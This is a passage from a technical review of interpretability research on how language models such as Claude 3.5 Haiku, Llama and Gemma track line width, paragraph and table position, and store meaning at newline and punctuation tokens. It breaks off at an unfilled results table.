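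Because of this compromise, the similarity between the vectors for two counts is high when the counts are close, drops below zero as they move apart, and becomes positive again at a greater distance. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing. It occurs because a narrow peak in similarity is a sum of many waves, and each wave takes up two dimensions, so six dimensions have room for only about three. They showed that the best possible compression of an idealised circle of counts has the same ripples, so the ripples alone are not evidence of a separate mechanism.

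### Comparing the count with the width

Haiku stores the width of a line at the line break that ends it, where a family of features responds to the number of characters since the previous line break. The heads that compute this width are partly different from those that count characters within a line. Gurnee and colleagues did not find out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It could use the longest width, or an average that gives recent lines more weight.

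To sense the end of a line, the model has to compare the count at the current token with the width at an earlier line break. Certain attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, do this by rotating one curve against the other. A toy version needs only a circle. Let each character correspond to 2 degrees, so that a count of $i$ sits at an angle of $2i$ degrees and a width of $k$ at $2k$ degrees. Their dot product is $\cos(2(i-k))$, which is highest when $i = k$. By then the line is already full. If the head first turns the count forward by 10 degrees, which is five characters, the dot product becomes

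$$\cos(2(i + 5 - k))$$

This is highest at a count of 45 for a width of 50, and at 75 for a width of 80. One fixed rotation therefore signals the end of the line five characters ahead, whatever the width.

One such head cannot tell how much room is left, because the cosine has the same value on both sides of its peak. In the toy, a second head with an offset of 15 characters removes the ambiguity:

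| Characters remaining | Count, at a width of 50 | Head with offset 5 | Head with offset 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.985 | 0.866 |
| 5 | 45 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| 15 | 35 | 0.940 | 1.000 |

The first head gives the same value for 0 and 10 remaining characters, but the second does not. The differences in the table are small because a circle at 2 degrees per character bends slowly. The extra bends in Haiku's curve make the real peaks sharper.

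Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads in several layers, and the heads in each set have different offsets. One head alone would give nearly the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The sum of the three heads' outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with the numbers of remaining characters evenly spaced along it.

Measurements on the heads' weights support this account. In the residual stream, the probe direction for a count is most similar to the direction for the same width, but the similarity is only about 0.25. Inside a boundary head, the similarity is close to 1, and the count's direction best matches that of a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern. Haiku therefore represents the two quantities in largely different directions until a boundary head aligns them.

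### Deciding whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, some features respond to the room left on the line, whatever word comes next. Later features also depend on the next word. In the aluminum prompt, the feature with the most influence on the prediction fires when the next word would overrun the line. Its two main inputs are a feature for the approaching boundary and a feature that promotes "aluminum". The overrun feature raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features fire when the next word would only just fit, and have the opposite effect.

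To see how the model combines room and word length, Gurnee and colleagues examined the residual stream at about 90% of the model's depth. They averaged it for each number of remaining characters and for each length of the next token, up to 15. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A simplified calculation shows why this is useful. Suppose the room left, $r$, lies along a unit vector $u$, and the length of the next word, $j$, lies along a unit vector $v$. The model can read off the difference with the direction $u - v$:

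$$(u - v) \cdot (r\,u + j\,v) = (r - j)(1 - u \cdot v)$$

If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, the result is exactly $r - j$. For `␣fathers`, the result is $6 - 8 = -2$, and a negative result means a line break. If $u$ and $v$ pointed in almost the same direction, the result would be close to zero whether or not the word fits.

The researchers applied the dividing plane from their averages to real text. It predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a random position before a break scored higher than a random position not before one 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from reducing the representation to three dimensions, and others from Haiku's wrong predictions of the next word.

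This is evidence of independent directions, but only for a narrow pair of properties. A word's length depends on its spelling and is only weakly related to its meaning. A full test would also cover the text's topic and grammar.

The late stages also mix formatting with word choice. Some of the features that promote a line break also lower the probability of long tokens in general. This makes sense because if the model is wrong about the break, the next word still has to be short enough to fit. However, Haiku does not seem to simply shift the probability of every word that is too long to the line break. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a prompt, the model's probabilities for the next token changed in ways that this rule does not explain.

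### What happens when researchers change the count

To test for specific effects, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace from one early layer. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose a lot when the next token was a line break and little otherwise. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size. They repeated the experiment with the two-dimensional subspace for remaining characters and got the same pattern.

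Removing directions could damage other features that share them. The researchers think this is unlikely for the count, and the ablation result supports them. They reason that the model uses the count at almost every token, and that a feature that is always active leaves little room for others along the same directions.

They also changed the count to chosen values. In the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average activation $\mu_{42}$ for the true count and added the average for another count $c$:

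$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

The researchers changed the stored character count at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, adjusting the count at the second-to-last token to keep the two consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation changed whether Haiku predicted a line break. Similar edits to the number of remaining characters also changed the prediction. These edits show that the model uses the specific number it has stored, which an ablation cannot show.

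These results come close to meeting the test of specific effects. The main reservation is that the loss on other tokens is an average. Word length matters mostly near the end of a line, where few tokens fall, so an effect on word choice there could fail to show up in the average. The features that lower the probability of long tokens suggest that such an effect exists.

### Symbols that disturb the count

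If heads count from the last line break, anything that draws their attention away from it should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in other kinds of text, some of the counting heads attend to the string `@@`. This string appears in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a program, and there it can make sense to start counting after the `@@` instead of the line break.

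The researchers then put `@@` into the aluminum prompt, where it has no function, without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to the symbol as well as to the line break, and the insertion disrupted Haiku's prediction of a break. The symbol also affected Haiku's answers to prompts that explicitly asked which of two lines was shorter. If the text after the `@@` was longer than the other line, Haiku picked the other line. Both results would be expected if the count restarted at the symbol.

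Not every odd string has this effect. The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions, half of which repeated a single character. In the original prompt, the line break had a probability of 0.79. Most pairs reduced that probability moderately, and the line break remained the most likely next token. The few that reduced it sharply were mostly code symbols or separators, such as `>>`, `}}`, `||` and `@@`. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to reduce the probability more. This is a correlation, but it fits the mechanism well and would be hard to explain if the strings were merely distracting.

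The illusion qualifies the claim that Haiku represents formatting separately from meaning. Replacing two characters with `@@` leaves the formatting unchanged, but the model behaves as if the line had become shorter. Its count depends on where it treats the line as beginning, and it has learned that a symbol can mark the start of a line in some documents.

### Do open models count in the same way?

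Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it matters whether the result holds in models anyone can download. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often various models predicted a line break where one was due.

| Models | Breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, four sizes | 12.3% to 19.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B and larger | 60.7% to 67.8% |
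| Gemma 2 | 71.1% to 78.1% |

The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410M. T-Tech suspects that the gap comes from the training data, especially the amount of formatted text in it. The tokenizers are a less likely cause, since they differ mainly in how they encode runs of spaces, which wrapped prose does not contain. But the two families also have different architectures, and nobody has tested the explanation by training the same model on both kinds of data.

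Inside the models, T-Tech found the same kind of representation as in Haiku. Linear probes could recover the position in the line, at layers that varied by model. For most models, the average activations formed a smooth curve, and three directions captured over 90% of its variation. GPT-2's curve was less regular, and its best probe had an $R^2$ of only 0.363. Probe accuracy does not always match how well a model predicts line breaks. The Gemma 3 models predicted between 63.9% and 75.1% of breaks correctly, but the best probe on Gemma 3 4B had an $R^2$ of only 0.491. A model may represent the count in a form that a linear probe captures poorly.

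The study is limited because its probes are only correlational and it used a single line width. When every line is about 150 characters wide, the number of characters already on the line and the number remaining always add up to about 150, so a probe that can read one can also read the other. The data therefore cannot show which one a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues could separate them because they varied the width.

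The single width may also have affected the shape of the curve. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, T-Tech found that the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the width of the lines. This could reflect the range of counts in the analysis rather than a period that the models use. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give a reason to suspect this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. The helix with a period of 155 that they fitted to Llama 3.1 8B captured 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when they extended the range to 300.

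Todd and colleagues also supplied the missing causal evidence. They removed the three main directions of the count curve from layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many characters too early the model broke its lines. At a width of 150, the average error rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect. Llama therefore uses these directions to break lines. The experiment doesn't show whether Llama also uses them for other predictions, because it measured only line breaks.

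As one control, the researchers built a second set of three directions from probes trained to read the count. Removing these directions had little effect at widths up to 150 but did more damage on wider lines. The model evidently doesn't always depend on the directions from which a probe can read the count.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a small add-on to the first six layers so that the count vectors moved closer to an ideal helix. They gave the model no feedback on its predictions, but its average error across all widths fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6. The helical shape seems to matter less than the accuracy of the count, since training a single probe to output the correct number reduced the error to 7.9.

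Two further results count against a neat separation. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. To get about two thirds of the improvement, they had to copy 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions in that layer. The training had evidently changed much more than the three directions it targeted. It also lowered the model's scores on unrelated tests, from 65.4% to 62.5% on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and from 52.5% to 49.8% on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. Ordinary training on line breaks left these scores almost unchanged. The loss could mean that the count overlaps with content, or it could be a side effect of the add-on, which changes the first six layers at every token.

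### Heads that count down to other targets

A boundary head compares the text's current length with its target length, and other tasks besides line breaking need this comparison too. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 attended to the target length in the prompt. Each was most active at a different stage of the sentence, and their combined output was largest just before the end.

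The same heads work when the model has to infer the target length. The researchers gave it two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and had it predict where a third would end. They then replaced the activations at the closing mark of each of the first two strings with those from a prompt whose strings had only 10 to 24 characters. The model then mostly predicted an end at about the shorter length, so it had stored the length at the closing mark, as Haiku stores line width at the line break. The curves for position and target length lined up as they do in Haiku's boundary heads, and had the same ringing.

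Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled the end of a sentence. They found such places near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, cryptographic hashes, and table cells padded with spaces to equal width. They chose these examples by hand, so the examples show the variety of uses but not how common each is. They did not test line breaking, and it is still unknown whether Llama uses the same heads for it.

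A feature that tracks the number of characters since the last line break can be a formatting feature, because that number is a property of the layout. The heads that compare a count with a target may not be specific to formatting, since in Llama the same heads handle both sentence length and table cells. A model can therefore represent formatting separately from meaning and still process it with general mechanisms.

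### Why these features looked like newline detectors

T-Tech also searched public feature dictionaries for features that track the position in a line. Feature 126269 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B is most active about 62 characters after a line break. Feature 44341 in layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B peaks at about 69 characters. In each dictionary, the 20 features that varied most with position had peaks spread across almost the whole line. The automatic labels for these features often sounded plausible but didn't describe their role in tracking position.

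The labelling procedure makes this mistake likely. For a feature that peaks at 62 characters, the tokens in the labelling model's examples are unrelated words and parts of words that share their distance from the previous line break. To detect this, the labelling model would have to count characters, which is hard for the same reason that line breaking is hard. It can much more easily detect that all the examples come from text with regular line breaks.

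People make the same mistake. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed to be vaguely about newlines, and could not tell them apart by reading examples. They saw the differences only when they plotted each feature's activity against the character count in text they had wrapped themselves. Probing without features had not worked either. They had begun with probes for a single number, had not distinguished the count from the line width, and had not expected the model to store the width only at line breaks. They worked out which quantities to look for by studying the features.

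Another family of features in the same study fires on line breaks, and each feature responds to how much room was left when the line ended. They are easy to mistake for plain newline detectors because their examples are all line breaks. Knowing how much room was left helps the model predict the next word, because a short word would have fitted on the old line. In the Gettysburg Address, the first line ends with six characters to spare, so the next word must have at least six letters. That rules out "the", "men" and most other common English words. These features respond only to layout, but the model uses them to predict words. They would therefore fail the test of specific effects even if the model represented formatting entirely separately from meaning, because in wrapped text the length of a line carries information about the next word.

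## Can a model tell a line break from the paragraph, table row or verse line it marks?

A line break can end a paragraph, a table row, a line of verse or a wrapped line of prose. GPT-2 receives the same token in all four cases, so it can distinguish them only by the surrounding text. In the wrapped Gettysburg Address, for example, the break after "seven years ago our" falls in the middle of a sentence and only marks where the line was wrapped.

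Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count normally restarts at every line break, whatever the break is for, so it tracks the mark. A feature for the paragraph would carry on through the break after "our" and restart only at a new paragraph. Two edits to a text can separate these kinds of feature:

| Edit | Feature for the mark | Feature for the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Add line breaks inside a paragraph | Restarts at each added break | Carries on |
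| Remove the break between two paragraphs | Carries on | Restarts, if the words show that a new paragraph has begun |

The condition in the last cell matters because writers choose where their paragraphs end, and the words often give no clue. In such places, no model could find the boundary without the break.

### Position in the sentence, the paragraph and the document

The most direct evidence of paragraph features in an ordinary model comes from Gemma 2 2B. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines dense latents, which are dictionary features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. The public whitespace features described earlier fire much less often. Every token has a position in its paragraph, so a feature for that position could well be dense.

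Dense features seem to reflect something in the model, though many researchers had suspected that they were a by-product of training the autoencoder. To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from the model's activations at layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer features did not have this effect.

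To find features for position, the researchers used public dictionaries with about 16,000 features per layer. They ran the model on 5,000 stretches of text, each 1,024 tokens long, and measured how far the residual stream extended along each dense feature's direction. They compared this measurement with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the input, which stood in for position in the sentence, the paragraph and the whole context.

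The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which is 1 if one quantity always rises with the other, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and 0 if there is no such trend. A feature counted as tracking a position if $|\rho| > 0.4$. Features that tracked position in the sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10 of the model's 26 layers, while those that tracked position in the context appeared throughout. The paper plots the correlations layer by layer and gives no total for any of the three groups.

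A correlation of 0.4 is a modest requirement, since two rankings correlated at that level share only 16% of their variation. Sun and colleagues chose it because the features above it stood apart from the rest in their plots. Sentence and paragraph features are also hard to separate, because the first sentence of a paragraph starts where the paragraph does. Features that correlated with distance from a full stop tended to correlate with distance from a line break too. The researchers counted features that passed both tests as sentence features, so their chart probably shows too few paragraph features.

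Feature 4341 in layer 5, which the researchers classify as a sentence feature, shows the difficulty. It is active at the start of sentences and especially strong on topic sentences. Topic sentences often open paragraphs, so the feature may combine sentence starts with paragraph starts. They point out that training does little to make an autoencoder keep two dense directions separate, so the autoencoder may learn mixtures of them.

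### The added-newline test

Sun and colleagues added line breaks to a text to test whether a feature tracks the line break or the paragraph, because measuring the distance from the last line break cannot distinguish the two. They looked at feature 8680 in layer 5, which is active at the beginnings of paragraphs, and describe it as "agnostic to artificially adding formatting newlines". In the caption to the example, they conclude that it encodes true paragraph position. In the main text, they say only that the result suggests this, but they extend the claim to paragraph features in general.

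If the result holds up, feature 8680 represents a unit of text that formatting usually marks, rather than the formatting itself, because its activity stayed the same when the formatting changed. The model could recognise some of the added breaks as irrelevant quite easily. For example, a break after "our" cannot end a paragraph, because the sentence is unfinished.

However, the evidence is thin. The paper shows the test for one feature, as coloured text, and reports no number for how much the activity changed. The feature could also be tracking blank lines rather than paragraphs. Blank lines have their own token in Gemma 2, so if the test paragraphs ended with blank lines and the added breaks were single ones, a feature that restarted at every blank-line token would also have ignored the added breaks. An experimenter could rule this out by putting blank lines in the middle of sentences, or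 separating real paragraphs with single breaks, and checking whether the feature still followed the paragraphs.

The test also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Sun and colleagues intervened on other kinds of dense feature, but relied on correlations and examples for the position features.

Position features can also arise in models trained on text without whitespace. Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, found them in MolFormer, a model trained on molecules written as unbroken strings of letters, digits and brackets. They were most common in the early layers. One fires on closing brackets and gets weaker along the string, with a correlation of −0.99. Models therefore seem to learn to track position in sequences generally, so a position feature in a text model may be unrelated to layout.

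### Changing the paragraph but not the text

The opposite experiment would change the paragraph structure but keep every token the same. This is impossible in an ordinary model because its only input is tokens and their order. Xiang (2026), in *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space*, built small models that receive the paragraph number as a separate input, which makes the experiment possible.

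Many language models encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the sequence, so the match between a query and a key depends on how many tokens lie between them. This distance doesn't indicate where paragraphs begin or end. A sequence of $n$ tokens has $n-1$ gaps, each of which may or may not contain a paragraph break, so there are $2^{n-1}$ ways to divide the sequence into paragraphs. Xiang's example, "This is what I love. You are the reason.", has 11 tokens if each full stop counts as one, so it can be divided in 1,024 ways.

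Xiang replaced each token's single position number with three: its paragraph's number in the document, its sentence's number in the paragraph and its own number in the sentence. The fifth token of the fourth sentence of the third paragraph has the position (3, 4, 5). Each number rotates its own part of the query and key, so an experimenter can change the paragraph number alone. The models had eight layers and 512 dimensions. Xiang trained them separately on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2), web pages (OpenWebText) and Python files, with three runs for each. In the Python files, a "paragraph" was a block of code between blank lines.

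In the example, Xiang gave the second sentence a new paragraph number without changing any token. Attention from "You" to the first sentence fell by 3.1 on a logarithmic scale that corrects for distance. If the correction was the same before and after, "You" kept about 4.5% of its earlier attention to that sentence. To test the effect beyond this one example, Xiang replaced the true paragraph numbers in trained models and measured the loss on new text. One replacement started a new "paragraph" at regular intervals, another used random labels with as many boundaries as the real text, and a third gave every token the same number.

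| Training and test text | Ordinary model | True numbers | Regular intervals | Random labels | Same number throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 2.385 | 2.383 | 2.480 | 2.641 | 2.720 |
| Wikipedia | 5.383 | 5.411 | 5.479 | 5.562 | 5.758 |
| Web pages | 5.593 | 5.622 | 5.683 | 5.720 | 5.922 |

The last four columns come from the same trained models with different inputs, and their order was the same in all nine runs. Replacing the true paragraph numbers with a constant raised the loss by 0.30 to 0.35, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by roughly 26% to 29%. The trained models therefore depend on the paragraph numbers themselves, not just on having some number in that place.

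The ordinary models (first column) received no paragraph numbers, yet they predicted text about as well as the models that did, and slightly better on Wikipedia and web pages. Supplying the true paragraph structure therefore brought no clear benefit. Either the ordinary models could work out whatever was useful about paragraphs from the tokens, or the information was of little use to models this small.

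### What a negative number means

Xiang also measured whether tokens attend less to each other when they belong to different paragraphs. The main measure, $U$, compares pairs of tokens at exactly the same distance:

$$U = \text{mean of } \log A_{\text{different paragraphs}} - \text{mean of } \log A_{\text{same paragraph}}$$

Here $A$ is attention averaged over all layers and heads. $U$ is negative when there is less attention across paragraphs than within them, which Xiang calls compression, and positive when there is more. $e^U$ is the ratio of attention across paragraphs to attention within them, so $U = -0.772$ means a ratio of about 0.46.

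The analysis had to match distances exactly. An earlier version grouped pairs into broad ranges of distance. On Wikipedia, pairs in neighbouring paragraphs were then about 185 tokens apart on average, compared with 167 for pairs in the same paragraph. This small mismatch produced a positive $U$ of about 0.11, even though $U$ was negative at every distance from 1 to 256.

The control for this measure was a model trained with random paragraph labels. Xiang drew new labels at every training step so that the model could not learn them. The table shows the lowest value of $U$ on a curve fitted to pairs one or more paragraphs apart.

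| Text | $U$, true paragraphs | Attention kept | $U$, random labels | Attention kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | −0.772 | 46% | −0.238 | 79% |
| Wikipedia | −0.481 | 62% | −0.220 | 80% |
| Web pages | −0.305 | 74% | −0.326 | 72% |

Random labels also lowered attention, so lower attention across a boundary is not by itself evidence that a model has learned anything about paragraphs. True paragraphs lowered it clearly more than random labels did for Python and Wikipedia, but the two did not detectably differ for web pages.

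A second scale in the same paper is easy to misread. It sets attention within a paragraph to 0 and attention across an average real boundary to 1:

$$\beta = \frac{D - D_{\text{within}}}{D_{\text{boundary}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

$D$ is the logarithm of attention after subtracting a straight-line trend with distance. A positive change in $\beta$ means that attention has fallen if $D_{\text{boundary}}$ is lower than $D_{\text{within}}$, and that it has risen if $D_{\text{boundary}}$ is higher. For example, if $D_{\text{within}}$ is 0 and $D_{\text{boundary}}$ is −0.5, a false paragraph break that lowers $D$ from 0 to −0.5 raises $\beta$ from 0 to 1.

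The sign therefore shows only whether attention moved towards or away from its level at a typical boundary. On web pages, false breaks changed $\beta$ by +0.91, to 1.07, so their effect was close to that of real ones. Merging two real paragraphs changed it by −1.30. Xiang describes splitting a paragraph as dilating attention and merging two as compressing it, which fits poorly with the worked example, where the split made attention fall. $U$ is a more reliable measure of the effect's direction.

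### Why this does not settle what ordinary models do

A model that receives the paragraph number does not have to infer it from line breaks, wording or other cues. Training also favors using the number, because it affects every match between a query and a key. The experiment shows how a model uses paragraph structure it is given. Xiang states that it does not show whether ordinary models represent paragraphs.

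Xiang probed the ordinary models for whether a token and the one before it belonged to the same paragraph. At the last layer, the accuracies for boundaries and non-boundaries averaged 61% on Wikipedia and 68% on the other two kinds of text. Guessing would give 50%. Models with true paragraph numbers scored 85% to 95%, but models with random labels scored 80% to 91%, so even a high score is weak evidence that a model knows about paragraphs. The ordinary models' low scores may also be weak evidence about larger models, because Xiang's models trained for only 5,000 steps.

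The models with true paragraph numbers responded mostly to the number, whatever the paragraphs were about. Attention fell slightly less at a boundary if a paragraph was similar in meaning to its neighbours. A difference of one standard deviation in similarity changed attention by only about 1.5%, after Xiang controlled for the paragraph's length, vocabulary and place in the document. The relation was about equally strong in all three kinds of text.

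Ordinary models do have features that divide a text by subject. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found pairs of dense features that point in nearly opposite directions and stay active over long runs of tokens. One often takes over from the other when the subject changes. In one document, one member of a pair in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another document, one member of the same pair was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

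To test these pairs, the researchers pushed the model towards one feature in a pair while it continued a text. A language model then judged which feature's earlier passages the continuation resembled. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the continuations that changed subject changed in the intended direction. For the best pairs, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when it saw passages from the same document, but in 53% to 80% when it saw passages from other documents. The features seem to separate the subjects within a document without standing for any particular subject. The experiment did not measure how often the subject changes at paragraph breaks, which would help link such features to layout.

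### Rows and columns

In a markdown table, a common plain-text format, each row is a line of text and vertical bars separate the cells:

```
| Item   | Price |
|--------|-------|
| Bread  | 3     |
| Apples | 2     |
```

In the lower rows, the first bar comes before a name and the second before a number. The two bars are the same symbol, so a model needs to track the column to predict what kind of cell follows.

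Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku on 20 synthetic markdown tables and found two families of features that fire on the bars. Features in one family specialise in particular rows, and features in the other specialise in particular columns. The researchers checked the row features at the first bar of each row. Both patterns were clear across the tables. A feature that only identified bars would fire equally in every cell, so it could not produce these patterns.

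The researchers also trained probes to predict row and column numbers in another set of larger tables. The probes' directions had the same ringing as those for the character count, and in three dimensions they traced a curve like the seam of a baseball. Haiku thus seems to represent position in a table much as it represents position in a line.

These features clearly represent more than the mark, but they could still be counts of marks. The row number equals the number of line breaks since the table began, and the column number equals the number of bars since the last line break. In a regular table, a feature that counts marks behaves the same as one that tracks position in the grid. The two would differ if a cell's text contained a bar, which markdown allows after a backslash, because a simple count of bars would then be one too high for the rest of the row. Gurnee and colleagues did not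 report a test of this kind, or an intervention to show how Haiku uses the table features.

They do offer one reason to think that models handle distance to a boundary separately from its type. The boundary heads can also work with other separators, such as blank lines or vertical bars. This is because one set of a head's weights compares the current position with the expected length, and another copies the type of separator. The same comparison could then serve both prose and tables, and only the copied separator type would differ.

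### When the layout is part of the meaning

So far, breaks have marked units that could exist without them. Two paragraphs printed on one line are still recognisably about two things, and a table can use commas instead of bars. In verse, however, the breaks create the lines, so there is no separate unit for them to mark. The Red Wheelbarrow, a short poem by William Carlos Williams, is a single sentence whose breaks divide "wheel" from "barrow" and "rain" from "water". Without them, it is an ordinary sentence about a wheelbarrow and some chickens.

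In *so much depends / upon / a whitespace*, Bhyravajjula, Walsh and colleagues (2025) compared the whitespace in about 19,000 published poems by 4,000 poets with that in 51,000 poems generated by language models and 12,000 unpublished poems from an online community. They also compared whitespace across periods and poetic forms. They treat whitespace as part of both a poem's meaning and its appearance, because it shows whether the poet followed a standard form or broke with it.

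A fair test of selective firing changes the layout and keeps the content the same, but in free verse, changing the layout can change the content. If moving a line break in such a poem changes a model's content features, those features may be correctly reflecting a change in meaning. The same caution applies to Python, although Python has exact rules for what an indent means and free verse has no such rules for line breaks.

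Rhymed and metrical verse would make a better test. In a Shakespeare sonnet printed as a paragraph, the rhymes still come every ten syllables or so, and a reader can work out where the lines end. A model with a feature for the verse line could in principle do the same. If the feature disappeared when the line breaks were removed, it would probably be a feature for the break itself. In free verse, both kinds of feature would disappear, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

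Whether a model can learn such a feature depends partly on its training data. Bhyravajjula and colleagues found that different text-processing methods can produce significantly different whitespace for poetry, so a model may have learned from copies of poems whose layout had already been altered by software. The researchers released 2,800 public-domain poems with their formatting preserved, which would suit experiments on line breaks. Their study examines texts, including some written by models, and not the features inside models.

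Layout can also depict things, as in ASCII art, where spaces and line breaks arrange letters and symbols into a picture. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, investigated how a model represents such pictures. Willison (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, quotes their central finding that one feature fires on the eyes of an ASCII face, on eyes in SVG (code that describes images as shapes), and on eyes in prose in several languages. They also found similar features for mouths, ears, and whole dogs and cats. The features depend on the rest of the picture, so the same symbol does not always activate the eye feature.

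An eye feature of this kind represents content, and a word, a drawing command or an arrangement of symbols can activate it. That would be a form of separation, since the same feature represents the meaning however the text expresses it. But layout would be one of the feature's inputs, so a change in spacing could change the representation.

The finding is preliminary, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like early results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. It also doesn't show how much the arrangement of the symbols matters. In a common ASCII drawing of a cat, the middle line is `( o.o )`, a string that a model could have learned to associate with a face without relating it to the lines above and below. One could test this by shifting each line of a less familiar drawing sideways by a different number of spaces, so that the symbols stay in the same order but no longer form a face.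 If the eye feature stayed equally active, it would be responding to a familiar string and not to the layout.

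## Do line-break and punctuation tokens also store the meaning of the text?

A line break or a full stop has almost no meaning of its own, but a patching experiment by Pochinkov and colleagues showed that the vector at a paragraph break can carry information about the next paragraph. If such vectors hold a lot of content, researchers can't assume that a model stores formatting at line breaks and meaning at words.

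Punctuation marks are symbols rather than formatting in the strict sense. This section includes them because tokenizers such as Llama 3's merge them with line breaks, and because both raise the question of what a model does with a token that means little by itself.

### The subject of the next paragraph

Pochinkov and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama 3.2 3B, using paragraphs the model had written. Besides patching, they trained a linear map from the activations at the paragraph break to the next paragraph's SONAR embedding. SONAR is an autoencoder that converts text into a vector of 1,024 numbers and back. They measured the similarity between the text each method produced and the real next paragraph.

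| How the text was produced | Mean cosine similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Continuing from an unpatched blank line | 0.20 |
| Continuing from a patched blank line | 0.43 |
| Continuing from a blank line and the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Decoding the trained map's output | 0.55 |
| Continuing from the whole preceding text | 0.82 |

The vector at the break is therefore about as useful as seeing the next five tokens. It carries the subject better than the details. A language model rated 76% of the map's texts as at least in a field related to the real paragraph's, compared with 43% for the patched blank line and 4% for the unpatched one. Only 15% of the patched texts and 3% of the map's texts shared details and some supporting facts with the original. For a real paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, the map produced text about a 2019 poetry conference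 in Cologne, while the patched prompt produced a conference report template with blanks for the year, place and speakers.

A vector could score well on these tests without containing anything about the text to come. Neighbouring paragraphs usually share a subject, so a record of the subject so far would also help predict the next paragraph. Also, in Llama 3.2, the vector often belongs to a single token that combines a full stop and a blank line.

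A second experiment avoids both problems. It used Gemma 2 9B, which has a separate token for the blank line, and pairs of paragraphs on different subjects, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. The researchers patched from each token near the break in turn. Over 20 pairs, the similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 for tokens before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. In the blockchain example, the similarity to the first paragraph fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25 at the same point. The blank-line token, which is pure formatting, therefore carries information about the subject of a paragraph the model has not yet begun.

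The information can come from the prompt rather than from a plan. In a related experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues asked the model for 50 words on cleaning a house and then 50 words on either monster trucks or a kidney disease, so it could copy the second subject from the instructions. To find where in the network the information lies, they combined the blank line's early-layer vectors from one prompt with its later-layer vectors from the other. Of the model's 42 layers, those from about 25 to 35 had the most influence on which subject it wrote about. The influence jumped again at the output layer, which they attribute to the choice of the first word.

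### Does the blank line trigger the change?

The sharp rise at the blank line suggests that this token causes the model to retrieve the next subject. To test this, Pochinkov and colleagues put blank lines in place of tokens up to ten positions before or after the real break, and patched from those positions. Similarity to the second paragraph was 0.62 at the original break, 0.45 five tokens earlier and 0.31 five tokens later. They conclude that a blank line can cause the model to form a plan in some cases but not generally.

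The two experiments may not be comparable, so the stronger conclusion their averages seem to support is uncertain. An inserted blank line five tokens early scored 0.45, far above the 0.12 for ordinary tokens before the break. But the score at the original break was 0.62 in one experiment and 0.48 in the other, even though the replacement changes nothing there. The effect also varied a lot from token to token.

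The effect plausibly depends on where the blank line appears, since a blank line in the middle of a sentence is poor evidence that a paragraph has ended. The paragraph-position feature in Gemma 2 2B continued through added line breaks, which suggests that models can take this into account. If so, the blank line is one of several cues, and the model retrieves the next subject when the text as a whole indicates a new paragraph.

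### Removing punctuation from the input

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the earlier text a single token's vector retains. They combined the token's vectors from all layers into one vector $e_i$ and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. The score is the reconstruction loss,

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

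so a low score means that the vector retains a lot. In the OPT, Phi and Llama families, the lowest losses came from punctuation and from determiners such as "the". Nouns had some of the highest. One possible reason is that a noun's vector has to represent the noun as well as its context, while a comma leaves more room for the context.

The researchers then deleted various kinds of tokens from the questions in two tests, MMLU and BABILong. BABILong hides a few relevant facts in long, unrelated text, here up to 4,000 tokens. The table gives the range of losses for four models.

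| Deleted from the input | Accuracy lost on MMLU (points) | Accuracy lost on BABILong (points) |
|---|---|---|
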